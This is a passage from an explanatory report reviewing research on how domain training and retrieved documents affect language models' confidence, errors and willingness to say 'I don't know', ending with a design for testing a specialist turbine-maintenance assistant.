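Keng and Sun's examination of the models' internal parts supports that reading. The two models relied on mostly the same parts, but the medical version gave more weight to a few that pushed it towards the answer "jargon". Adjusting the weights of the parts raised the medical version's accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1% but slightly lowered the parent's, from 58.8% to 57.8%.

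There is also some doubt about the answer key. The experts who annotated the original data picked terms that would be hard for someone with at most a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun then reclassified some of these as ordinary because their medical definitions resembled everyday ones. All 367 of those errors concern reclassified terms, and a few of the answers may be defensible.

The definitions test is better evidence of overconfidence, because a bias towards "jargon" can't affect a choice among five definitions. In Keng and Sun's calibration plots for this test too, the medical version was less accurate than its high confidence implied, while the parent's confidence was closer to its accuracy.

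The cause of the overconfidence is less clear. According to Tsinghua C3I's *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical*, the model was trained on 410,000 medical examples and then given preference training on more than 100,000 comparisons between replies. Either stage could have raised the model's confidence. Keng and Sun acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of domain training. They tried to train a controlled version, but it wasn't reliable enough to test.

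The medical training did help on a group of medical question sets, where Tsinghua C3I reports a score of 76.8 for the medical version and 71.4 for the parent. A team would therefore have seen a clear improvement if it had tested only exam questions, but a decline if it had tested only jargon. These results come from a single pair of models, so they show that a specialist can end up more overconfident than its parent, not that specialists usually do.

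### A legal model that abstains more

A comparison in law has the opposite result. In *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 8,920 short questions about cases and legislation, such as who wrote a court's majority opinion. The models included Mistral-7B and SaulLM, a version of Mistral-7B trained further on legal text. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and one version also told the models to answer "I don't know" when they didn't know. The numbers of wrong answers below are calculated from the published precision and abstention rates.

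| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no mention of abstaining | 59.5 | 39.7 | 0.8 |
| SaulLM, no mention of abstaining | 62.9 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, told it could abstain | 59.4 | 34.8 | 5.8 |
| SaulLM, told it could abstain | 48.9 | 11.3 | 39.8 |

SaulLM and Mistral were almost equally accurate when the instructions didn't mention abstaining. The option to abstain cut SaulLM's wrong answers by more than two thirds and Mistral's by about an eighth. The human surveys suggest the opposite pattern, with people who have a little knowledge saying "don't know" less often than people with none.

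SaulLM also tended to abstain on questions it would have answered wrongly. If its other answers stayed the same, it gave up about 14 right answers per 100 questions to avoid about 26 wrong ones. Without the worked examples, though, it abstained on 85.6% of the questions, and about 40% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. That is close to its 39% error rate when it answered everything, so its choice of questions was little better than random.

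Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on k, the number of right answers needed to offset one wrong answer. With the worked examples, SaulLM scores higher than Mistral once k exceeds about 0.45. A system that never answers scores higher than Mistral once k exceeds 1.7, and higher than SaulLM once k exceeds 4.3. El Hamdani and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so some of the 11.3 wrong answers may have been hesitant.

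However, El Hamdani and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of each model, and these share a base model but were tuned separately. *SaulLM-7B* (2024) describes an instruction-tuning stage that used synthetic data alongside the legal material, while Mistral's developers did their own tuning. The two assistants therefore differ in both legal and general training, and either could explain SaulLM's readiness to say "I don't know".

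Many specialist models have no general counterpart that differs only in domain training. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024) reports that the instruction tuning of leading general models was hard to reproduce, and that its own models followed general instructions slightly less well. *UltraMedical* (2024) describes earlier medical models that were trained from the base versions of Llama 3 on a mix of about 410,000 medical and 190,000 general examples. No existing assistant differs from these models only in medical training, so the developers would have to create one by training the same base models on the general examples alone.

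### Nine specialists and their exact parents

Exact pairs do exist for small models in law, finance and health. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on each field separately, using about 9,500 examples for health and 15,000 each for law and finance. The models were then tested on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw fluent but false answers from models. The score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers in a list of true and false ones, averaged over three training runs.

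| Model | Parent | After health | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 0.374 | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.355 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.531 | 0.462 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.456 | 0.456 |

Health training raised the probability Gemma gave to false answers from 47% to 54%. Law and finance training slightly lowered it for Llama. Scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of at most 0.013, so Gemma probably did get worse on health and finance, but Paramkusham did no formal significance tests.

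Paramkusham calls the score "factual calibration", but it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, and the questions cover many subjects besides the one the model trained on. The experiment does show that training on the same material can move two parent models' scores in opposite directions, so a result from one model family is weak evidence about another. A search found no exact pair of specialist and parent models in law, finance or natural science whose calibration anyone had measured on questions from the field itself.

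An earlier version of Paramkusham's paper reported that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests after legal training. The corrected figure was 10%. The program that detected refusals looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the fine-tuned model often used a curly one. In a count of abstentions, the same error could make a specialist model appear to have stopped saying "I don't know" when only its punctuation had changed.

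### Prompts that suit one of the models

Even when a specialist model is compared with the exact model it was trained from, on identical questions, the wording of the prompt can determine which one scores higher. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the models they came from on 13 sets of medical questions. It also made this kind of comparison for two medical models that read images.

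One study compared medical language models with the models they were adapted from, and searched for the best prompt for each model separately. For prompts with three worked examples, it tried 110 combinations of format and examples on held-out questions. It counted a win only if the difference in accuracy was statistically significant. The medical models won 12.1% of comparisons, lost 38.2% and tied in the rest.

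Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison the way they say developers often do it. They chose the prompt to suit the medical model, gave the same prompt to the parent, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win. Without worked examples, the medical language models' win rate rose from 9.4% to 70.5%, and the image models' rose from 6.3% to 62.5%. Some of the increase comes from dropping the significance test, which turned ties into wins or losses, so these figures overstate the effect of the prompt alone.

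The study measured accuracy, not confidence, but there is little reason to think confidence is unaffected by the prompt. In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, adding the chat format alone changed calibration. Giving both models the same instructions therefore isn't enough if someone wrote them with the specialist in mind. Choosing the best prompt for each model is a fairer way to judge what the training did, though the prompts the two systems would actually use are more relevant to what users will experience.

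Jeong and colleagues also suggest a reason why the extra training achieved so little. Most of the medical models had trained on articles from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research that is often already included in the text used to train general models. If the parent models were trained on PubMed too, these comparisons measure the effect of more medical training on models that already had some.

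### When the models are unrelated

General models are already overconfident on specialist questions. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models on questions about medical images. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 points, and larger models were no better calibrated. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that general models consistently overestimated their accuracy on legal questions too. Overconfidence in a specialist model is therefore no evidence that its domain training did any harm.

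Several studies compare specialist models with general models from other families. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked four models to answer 1,179 questions about medical images and state their confidence. The medical model LLaVA-Med had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 44.3%, compared with 27.7% for the general model Molmo. Du and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on specialist data may impair calibration.

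Their results give two reasons to doubt that. First, LLaVA-NeXT, a general model that is closer to LLaVA-Med because both build on Mistral-7B, had an ECE of 32.7%. Using it as the comparison shrinks the 16.6-point gap by about 5 points. Second, the best-calibrated of the four models was another medical model, MedVLM-R1, at 25.6%. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts questions and receives a reward that depends on its answers. This is closer than ordinary fine-tuning to the feedback that restrained people in the zombie task, though one model is too few to test the idea. For all four models, confidence was of little use for picking out errors, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56.

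Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* that general models' responses were free of medical hallucinations 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for medical models. The general models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the medical models included Meditron and Med-Alpaca, which are much older and weaker. A hospital choosing between these products would have good reason to prefer the general ones. But the difference would probably exist even if medical training only improved models, and the figures count false content regardless of how confident the models were in it.

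The result reverses when the general models are weaker. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge simple medical statements, such as whether a drug is unsafe for people with a given condition. Two medical models, Meditron-7B and MeLLaMA-13B, were right 82% and 83% of the time, while the general Llama 3 models averaged 68%. Three quarters of the statements were false, so always answering "false" would have scored 75%.

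The medical models were also better calibrated than the general ones on Li's plots. MeLLaMA's accuracy stayed close to its confidence from about 50% upwards, although Meditron was overconfident between 40% and 80%. This contradicts any simple rule that medical training causes overconfidence. But the general models had between three and eight billion parameters, so MeLLaMA was larger than all of them and Meditron larger than most. In both Kim's study and Li's, the stronger group of models looked better, as we would expect even if medical training had no effect on confidence.

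### Comparing fields instead of models

Another approach keeps the model the same and compares fields in which it has had different amounts of training. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It measured confidence by asking each model for a number and by asking which of two questions it was surer of. Models were more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than in common ones such as Python, and weaker models were more overconfident than stronger ones.

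Comparing languages is a poor substitute for comparing amounts of training, because nobody varied the training. The models have seen less COBOL than Python, but the two languages also differ in how hard the questions are and how good the available teaching material is.

Arithmetic also explains part of the pattern, much as it does in the human Dunning-Kruger plots. Suppose a model states 85% confidence in every answer. If it gets 90% right in Python and 50% in COBOL, it is underconfident by five points in Python and overconfident by 35 in COBOL. Its overconfidence grows as accuracy falls, even though its stated confidence stays the same.

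If overconfidence really did fall as models got more training in a language, that would count against the worry about partial training. But the comparison includes no language that the models had no training in, so it couldn't show whether overconfidence first rises with a little training.

In a small experiment, the study compared untrained models with versions trained on one programming language and on eight, and measured how strongly overestimation correlated with performance across languages. The rank correlation was 0.775 without the training, 0.921 after training on one language and 0.831 after training on eight. The paper concludes that specialising strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect, and that narrow training strengthens it more than broad training.

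That would be directly relevant, but the numbers are weak evidence. "Overestimation" here is the difference between the two measures of confidence, not between confidence and accuracy. The correlations are positive, so overestimation rose with performance, which is the opposite of a Dunning-Kruger pattern. The paper also reports the same correlation and the same p-value, about two in a hundred million, for its comparisons of 37 languages and of six models. Six models can be ranked in only 720 ways, so a rank correlation among them can't have a p-value below about 0.003.

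Even a sound correlation would not show whether training makes a model more confidently wrong. Training could reduce overconfidence in all eight languages but leave the remaining differences more neatly ordered. The correlation would then rise while the number of confident errors fell.

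## Checking whether retrieved documents suppress "I don't know"

A retrieval system is easy to compare fairly with its parent, which is the same model with search switched off. Any change in the answers therefore comes from the added text or the instructions that accompany it.

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the developer splits the documents into short passages, and a small program may turn the user's question into a search query. A search program called the retriever then picks a set number of passages, which go to the model with the question and an instruction. The retriever will usually return something even if the document store doesn't contain the answer, so the model tends to receive passages about a neighbouring subject instead.

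A tester has to separate sufficient, incomplete and irrelevant text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines text as sufficient if it supports at least one plausible answer to the question. Incomplete text is about the right subject but lacks something the answer needs, and irrelevant text is about something else. Suppose the question is where Bob was born. A passage stating that Bob's mother was born in New York is incomplete. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

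By this definition, sufficient text can still be wrong. If a document gives the wrong birthplace for Bob, a model that repeats it makes an error, but not because the text was incomplete. *NOVA* (2026) puts passages that support a wrong answer in a separate category, which seems wise for testers to do too.

Sorting texts this way doesn't require an answer key. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult question-text pairs.

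### An early warning

Joren and colleagues reported that retrieval made models abstain less. Abstention fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, while overall performance improved. They suggested that any added text may raise a model's confidence, but didn't test this explanation.

The study doesn't say which dataset these figures come from, and they can't all come from the same one. It used 452 questions from FreshQA, whose answers change over time, and 500 each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA, which often require combining several facts. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA. GPT-4o's 34.4% doesn't match any whole number of questions out of 452, but it is exactly 172 out of 500. Claude's 52% doesn't fit any of the three datasets, because adding it to Claude's reported share of correct answers gives more than 100% on each.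 The direction of the change is probably more reliable than its size.

A fall in abstention also isn't necessarily bad. The pages supplied with FreshQA were sufficient for 77.4% of its questions, so a system that abstained only when the pages were insufficient would abstain on about 23%. Gemini's 18.6% abstention rate is close to that, if it also comes from FreshQA. Gemini declined every FreshQA question without retrieval and answered about 78% correctly with it.

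Whether errors rise is a separate question. Joren and colleagues published full results for a smaller model, Mistral 7B, with retrieval alone and after fine-tuning on 2,000 questions paired with retrieved passages and correct answers.

| Mistral 7B, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, no retrieval | 6.6 | 63.6 | 29.8 |
| MuSiQue, retrieval | 28.8 | 59.4 | 11.8 |
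| MuSiQue, retrieval and fine-tuning | 31.4 | 68.6 | 0 |
| HotpotQA, no retrieval | 32.0 | 60.4 | 7.6 |
| HotpotQA, retrieval | 46.6 | 44.2 | 9.2 |
| HotpotQA, retrieval and fine-tuning | 43.4 | 56.6 | 0 |

On MuSiQue, retrieval cut abstention by more than half and still reduced the number of wrong answers, because right answers replaced the abstentions. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval ended abstention. On MuSiQue, the model then gave more wrong answers than it had with no domain material. Joren and colleagues kept whichever version of the fine-tuned model got the most questions right, a selection rule that rewards guessing.

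Error rates were higher when the retrieved text was insufficient to answer the question. On the 115 human-labelled pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong on 3.2% of questions with sufficient text and 36.5% of those without it. The figures were 14.3% and 40.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 12.7% and 15.4% for GPT-4o. However, the two groups contain different questions, and those without sufficient text may be harder. The comparison also includes no results without retrieval, so it can't show that insufficient text caused the errors.

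### Newer models and more searching

All of those models date from 2024. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, including recent ones, on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The document store was a fan-written wiki as it stood in March 2025. Of the questions, 300 were about things that appeared on the wiki only later, so the right response to those was to admit not knowing.

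One such question is how much protection copper horse armor provides. The retrieved pages cover leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B made up an answer of eight points, when the true figure is four. With retrieval, it abstained.

Thakur and colleagues found that a single search returning five passages significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and "thinking" setting. This seems to contradict Joren's result because the two studies counted different things. Joren's questions all had answers, which the text often supplied, whereas Thakur and colleagues measured abstention only where it was correct. A good retrieval system should abstain less on questions like Joren's and more on questions where abstention is correct.

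The improvement shrank when the system searched more thoroughly. Compared with a single search, letting models request up to two more rounds significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 combinations. Average accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered correct abstention, and rewriting the query and re-ranking the results lowered it for all 12 models tested. This resembles the growing overconfidence of Oskamp's clinicians. A possible reason is that better searching finds passages that look more like an answer, even when the store doesn't contain one.

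Some models denied that the thing they were asked about existed, instead of abstaining or guessing. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would therefore give no protection. Thakur and colleagues didn't count such denials as correct abstentions, but the findings about retrieval hold either way. An assistant that tells an engineer a new turbine part doesn't exist is making a confident error rather than admitting that it doesn't know.

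### What retrieved text does to confidence

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave small open models ten passages and varied how many contained the answer. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on Chinese factual questions, calculated from the published rates.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
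| No passages | 40 | 57 | 3 |
| Ten passages, none with the answer | 11 | 53 | 36 |
| Ten passages, one with the answer | 86 | 14 | 0 |

When the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer, the model abstained far more often, but mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. It declined 35.5% of the questions it could normally answer from memory. Zhou and colleagues call these passages irrelevant, but they chose them by searching for text that resembled the question, so many were probably related but incomplete.

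They also measured how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy on the questions they answered. One measure of confidence was how often 16 answers to the same question agreed. By this measure, a Llama model's Brier score (lower is better) on English questions rose from 0.127 without passages to 0.192 with ten useless ones, but fell to 0.026 when one of the ten contained the answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models become overconfident when no passage helps and well calibrated when one does.

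The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. When the models stated their confidence in words or numbers, useless passages improved the Brier score in both languages and for all four ways of asking. With one prompt, it fell from 0.445 to 0.139. The comparison also excludes declined questions. The models declined many more questions when given useless passages, so the scores cover different sets of answers.

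In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 2,206 multiple-choice medical exam questions. They added either an explanation containing the answer or three texts from unrelated questions. The models had to choose an option, so they couldn't abstain. Each cell below gives average confidence, then accuracy, for tests where the added text came before the question. The confidence figures are calculated from the published averages for right and wrong answers.

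| Model | No text | Text with the answer | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 57%, 52% | 96%, 86% | 85%, 52% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61%, 49% | 81%, 89% | 59%, 47% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63%, 60% | 81%, 90% | 66%, 46% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40%, 38% | 50%, 73% | 39%, 32% |

Unrelated texts raised Phi-3.5's confidence from 57% to 85%, while its accuracy stayed at 52%. Qwen2.5 72B also became overconfident, but mainly because its accuracy fell. The other two models' confidence hardly changed, and Ozaki and colleagues conclude that unrelated text rarely raises confidence. Text containing the answer had a large effect on Llama 2's calibration, making it underconfident. The experiment didn't include incomplete text, since the mixed condition always contained the answer.

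Recent commercial models have shown a similar problem when they search the web. *Look It Up* (2025) asked four of them to state their confidence with and without search. Search raised overall accuracy, but ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5, from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini, from 0.14 to 0.26 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Brier score rose from 0.16 to 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. These figures combine answers based on sufficient pages with the rest, so they don't show which kind of text made the models' stated confidence less accurate.

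The problem may be specific to searching. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) compared models that search the web with models that run computer code. Reinforcement learning made the searching model more accurate on one set of factual questions (from 34.3% to 43.1%) but also more overconfident (from a score of 0.901 to 0.948). On a set of mathematics problems, the same kind of training made the code-running model more accurate (from 48.6% to 77.0%) and slightly less overconfident (from 0.913 to 0.890). Running code produces an error or a definite result, which is a little like the feedback that restrained beginners in the zombie task, whereas search results don't show whether they are sufficient.

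### How much depends on the instructions

Retrieval systems usually include an instruction for when the retrieved text doesn't help, and that instruction can matter more than the text. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) told a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise reply "Not enough information". Each condition had 147 runs.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
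|---|---|---|---|
| No passages, told to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Normal retrieved passages | 77.6% | 10.2% | 12.2% |
| True but irrelevant passages | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When given irrelevant passages, the model abstained every time, even on questions it could answer without them. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers without passages, but "Not enough information" when the normal search failed to find relevant ones. Joren's figures suggest the opposite failure.

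Retrieval lowered both accuracy and errors by six points, though Fasolino emphasises the drop in accuracy. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns (k = 1), the two systems score the same, and if it loses more, the system with retrieval scores higher. The test used only 37 different questions about well-known subjects, and the model without passages necessarily had different instructions. It demonstrates well what an instruction can do, but it doesn't indicate how often models behave this way.

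Larger models follow such an instruction less rigidly. Itai and colleagues told 15 models to answer from the passages and to say when the evidence was missing. The questions were about invented companies and products, so the models couldn't answer from memory. In English, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly handled 96.7% of the questions that called for abstention, GPT-5 93.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.3% and o3 83.3%. But Claude Sonnet 4 also abstained on 37% of the questions that the passages did answer, compared with 9% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% for o3.

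In *I Don't Know*, Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026) tested relevant, incomplete and irrelevant passages on the same questions, which few other experiments have done. They wrote a relevant passage for each of 30 questions and made an incomplete version, usually by deleting the sentences that gave the answer. For the irrelevant passage, they used one written for another question. They told GPT-4.1 to answer only from the passage and let it choose "I don't know".

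GPT-4.1 answered confidently on 22 of the 30 questions with relevant text and on only slightly fewer, 19, with incomplete text, from which the answer had been deleted. With irrelevant text, which was about a different subject, it almost always chose "I don't know". Di Scala and colleagues then asked the model to be honest about its certainty and gave it a score for how closely the passage matched the question. Confident answers fell from 19 to 6 on incomplete text, but also from 22 to 12 on relevant text.

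Only six of the 30 questions were factual. The others asked about preferences, morals or contested opinions, where a confident answer isn't necessarily wrong. Even so, the result suggests a limit to what instructions can do. An instruction to abstain if the text doesn't contain the answer is easy to follow when the text is about something else, but harder when the text is on topic, because the model first has to detect what is missing.

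### Specialist products

The best-known test of specialist retrieval products, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), put more than 200 legal questions, fixed in advance, to GPT-4 and three research tools that search legal databases before answering. People checked the responses. The figures below come from summaries in *Trust But Verify*, a newsletter for lawyers, and Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. GPT-4's share of right answers is 100% minus the other two columns. "Incomplete" covers refusals and answers without proper support from sources.

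| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Incomplete | Wrong, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49 | 43 | 8 | 47% |
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 17 | 18 | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 33 | 25 | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19 | 17 | 63 | 47% |

All three specialist tools gave fewer wrong answers and more incomplete ones than GPT-4, the opposite of what we would expect if partial training made systems more confidently wrong. Stanford HAI, which helped run the study, calls the reduction in errors substantial but the remaining errors alarming.

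The last column shows that the tools achieved this in different ways. Lexis+ AI gave better answers, while Ask Practical Law AI mostly gave fewer, and a lawyer who got a complete answer from it was about as likely to be misled as one using GPT-4. If a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a right one does good, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 are no better than a system that never answers. Lexis+ AI remains better than such a system until a wrong answer does almost four times as much harm as a right one does good.

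This test compares products as a buyer would, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieved documents. The tools may not run on GPT-4, and they differ in their instructions as well as their documents. The test also didn't measure confidence, and the products are now more than two years old.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a more recent test of general-purpose retrieval products, found that 98% of the wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai cited sources, and all of those from Google's Gemini File Search came with retrieved passages. The paper concludes that the products usually err when the search finds something that doesn't settle the question and the model answers anyway. That is plausible, but the percentages don't establish it, because right answers presumably came with sources nearly every time too, and a citation shows only that the search returned something. The percentages do show that users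 can't assume an answer is right because it comes with a source.

### Passages that almost answer the question

Retrieved text can be incomplete in different ways. Models abstained when given a page about horse armor that omits copper, but GPT-4.1 usually still answered when given Di Scala's passages with the key sentence removed. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) examines passages that give the right category but not the specific answer, which seem especially likely to cause errors.

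In one of their examples, the question is which disease lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fats, but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader category. The passage is accurate and rules out almost every other disease, but it doesn't specify which type of hyperlipidemia.

Three small models chose one of five diseases or "Not enough information to tell". Some passages named the exact disease, some named only its family, and some discussed the drug without mentioning either. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

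| Model | Exact disease named | Only the family named | Neither named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72 / 4 / 25 | 27 / 18 / 55 | 14 / 3 / 84 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 77 / 15 / 8 | 37 / 45 / 18 | 31 / 24 / 45 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 73 / 8 / 20 | 30 / 27 / 43 | 15 / 10 / 75 |

Every model gave the most wrong answers when the passage named only the family. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because the models also made more wrong guesses on these questions without any passage. Rayeed and colleagues therefore measured how much each passage changed the response to its own question. On this measure, passages that named only the family lowered abstention by 13.8 points compared with passages that named neither.

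They also edited the passages for 130 questions without changing the questions themselves. Replacing the exact disease with its family lowered abstention by 17.4 points compared with deleting the sentence, which is strong evidence that the broad category itself encourages models to answer. The same pattern appeared in a larger model with 14 billion parameters and on questions about which species eat or pollinate which others. Explicitly telling models to abstain when the passage names only a broad category didn't stop it. Filtering out low-confidence answers didn't either, so these errors can't simply be hesitant guesses that a confidence threshold would catch.

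The multiple-choice format probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in conversation. Knowing the disease family helps a model choose from a list of five diseases, but when Rayeed and colleagues removed the options from a smaller set of questions, no model produced the exact answer from a passage that named only the family. How often the effect matters also depends on which documents the system can retrieve. For the drug facts they checked, Wikipedia and medical abstracts together named the exact disease 22.5% of the time, only the family 13.3% and neither 64.2%.

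Retrieved text is therefore most likely to produce confident errors when it narrows the answer down without giving it. A turbine manual that lists torque settings for a whole product line, but not for the specific model, would be riskier than a manual for a different machine. Text on another subject more often makes the model abstain needlessly, at least when the instructions allow it to abstain.

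But even the most tempting incomplete passages, which named only the disease's family, made the models in Rayeed's experiment say "I don't know" more often than they did with no passage. Passages that named neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 points over having no passage, so those that named only the family must have raised it by about 15 points.

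## Running a test that would detect the effect

Anyone who has to judge a particular specialist model needs to test it, because published experiments don't show how its calibration would change with the amount of domain training. Suppose a firm that services turbines has 50,000 questions and answers from its maintenance records and wants to turn a general chat model into an assistant for its engineers. The test compares several versions of that assistant, called arms, on the same set of questions.

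### Building the arms

| Arm | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Format control: parent fine-tuned on the answer format, with no new turbine facts | Unchanged parent | Fine-tuning itself |
| Parent fine-tuned on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 turbine examples | Format control | The turbine facts |
| The same three arms | Unchanged parent | Everything the training did |
| Parent given sufficient, incomplete or irrelevant text | Parent with the same instructions but no text | The text |

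For the format control, the firm would fine-tune the parent model on general questions it already answers correctly, with the same layout and answer length as the turbine examples. Pletenev's results suggest that training on short answers may be enough to stop a model from abstaining. Without the control, a tester would blame the turbine facts for that change.

The control may also become more confident, because training on known answers can raise a model's confidence by itself, as it did in Wang's experiments. An arm might therefore be more overconfident than the parent but not than the control. In that case, the firm would still have a worse assistant, but choosing different turbine facts probably wouldn't improve it.

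The 500 examples should be part of the 5,000, and the 5,000 part of the 50,000, so that the arms differ in how much material they get and not in which material. The number of training steps also matters, and four passes through 50,000 examples take a hundred times as many steps as four passes through 500. Repetition caused most of the damage in Khan and Misri's experiment, so it is worth adding an arm that goes through the 500 examples 40 times, which takes as many steps as the 5,000-example arm. Ideally each dose would have its own format control with the same number of steps. Results also vary between training runs on identical data, so the firm should train every arm at least three times.

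For the retrieval arms, each question needs three passages: one that contains the answer, the same passage without the decisive sentence, and one of similar length about a different machine. Editing a single passage, as Rayeed and colleagues did, keeps the question constant. The comparison arm gets the retrieval instructions but no text, because the instructions alone can change abstention. Another arm should use the text that the firm's search program returns, to measure how often each kind of passage appears. If the finished product will combine fine-tuning with retrieval, that combination needs its own arm.

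### Writing four sets of questions

| Questions | Turbine example | What would be a bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | A reworded question from the training examples | Wrong answers, which mean the training didn't work |
| Untaught | A torque setting that appears in no training example | Confidence rises more than accuracy |
| Outside the field | The filing deadline for a tax return | The model loses facts that the parent knew, or becomes surer of everything |
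| Unanswerable | The torque setting for a part that doesn't exist | Any confident answer |

Before any training, the firm should pick facts at random from its records for the untaught questions and remove them from every training set. Taught and untaught questions would then be equally hard on average, which they wouldn't be if someone wrote the untaught ones later from unused pages. The firm has to remove every mention of each fact, not just individual questions, because the same torque setting may appear in a dozen records.

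Taught questions should come from the smallest training set, since that is the only material all the trained arms have seen. Untaught questions should cover some parts whose names resemble those in the training material and some whose names don't, because in Kaplan's experiments the damage was greatest where names were similar. An engineer has to confirm that the unanswerable questions have no answer, since an invented part number might appear in another manufacturer's catalogue.

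To keep AA-Omniscience hard enough, Jackson and colleagues tried out its questions on models from many developers. That is sensible for ranking strong models, but dropping questions that the parent finds too easy would distort a before-and-after test. Suppose the parent knows nothing about a set of four-option questions and gets 25% right by guessing. If the tester keeps only the questions the parent got wrong, its score becomes zero. A retrained version that also knows nothing, but guesses differently, could score up to 25% on the same questions, and the training would appear to have taught it something.

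### Choosing how to read confidence

Answer probabilities come directly from the model's output, without a second question that could affect them. They work well for multiple-choice questions. In free text, they depend on the wording as well as the answer, so the probability of a single answer is split between phrasings such as "45 newton metres" and "tighten to 45 Nm". Some companies also don't provide these probabilities for their models.

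Another method, called P(True), is to show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability the model assigns to the word "true". This suits free-text answers better because the question is about the answer rather than its wording, but it still requires access to output probabilities.

Asking for confidence as a percentage works with any product that returns text. Asking for a phrase, such as "high" or "very low", comes closest to what people read in an ordinary reply, but someone then has to convert the phrases into numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven phrases and spaced them evenly between 0 and 100%, which made "high" equal to 83%. A different scale would have changed the overconfidence gap they measured.

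They applied all four methods to the same six pairs of models. The table gives the average ECE and how much more confident the chat assistants were in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's.

| Way of reading confidence | ECE, base models | ECE, chat assistants | Extra confidence in own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 0.06 | 0.22 | – |
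| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 16 points |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 18 points |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 | 27 points |

Probabilities did much better than words or percentages here, partly because the test covered all four options of each question, including the three wrong ones. A model that is 80% sure of each of the four options gets a terrible score, even if 80% was the right confidence for the one it chose. Such inconsistency was common. When the models rated answers presented as their own, their confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method, although only one option could be right. A tester can run the same check on a few dozen questions. If the totals are far above 100%, the numbers may still show that one arm is more confident than another, but they shouldn't be read as probabilities.

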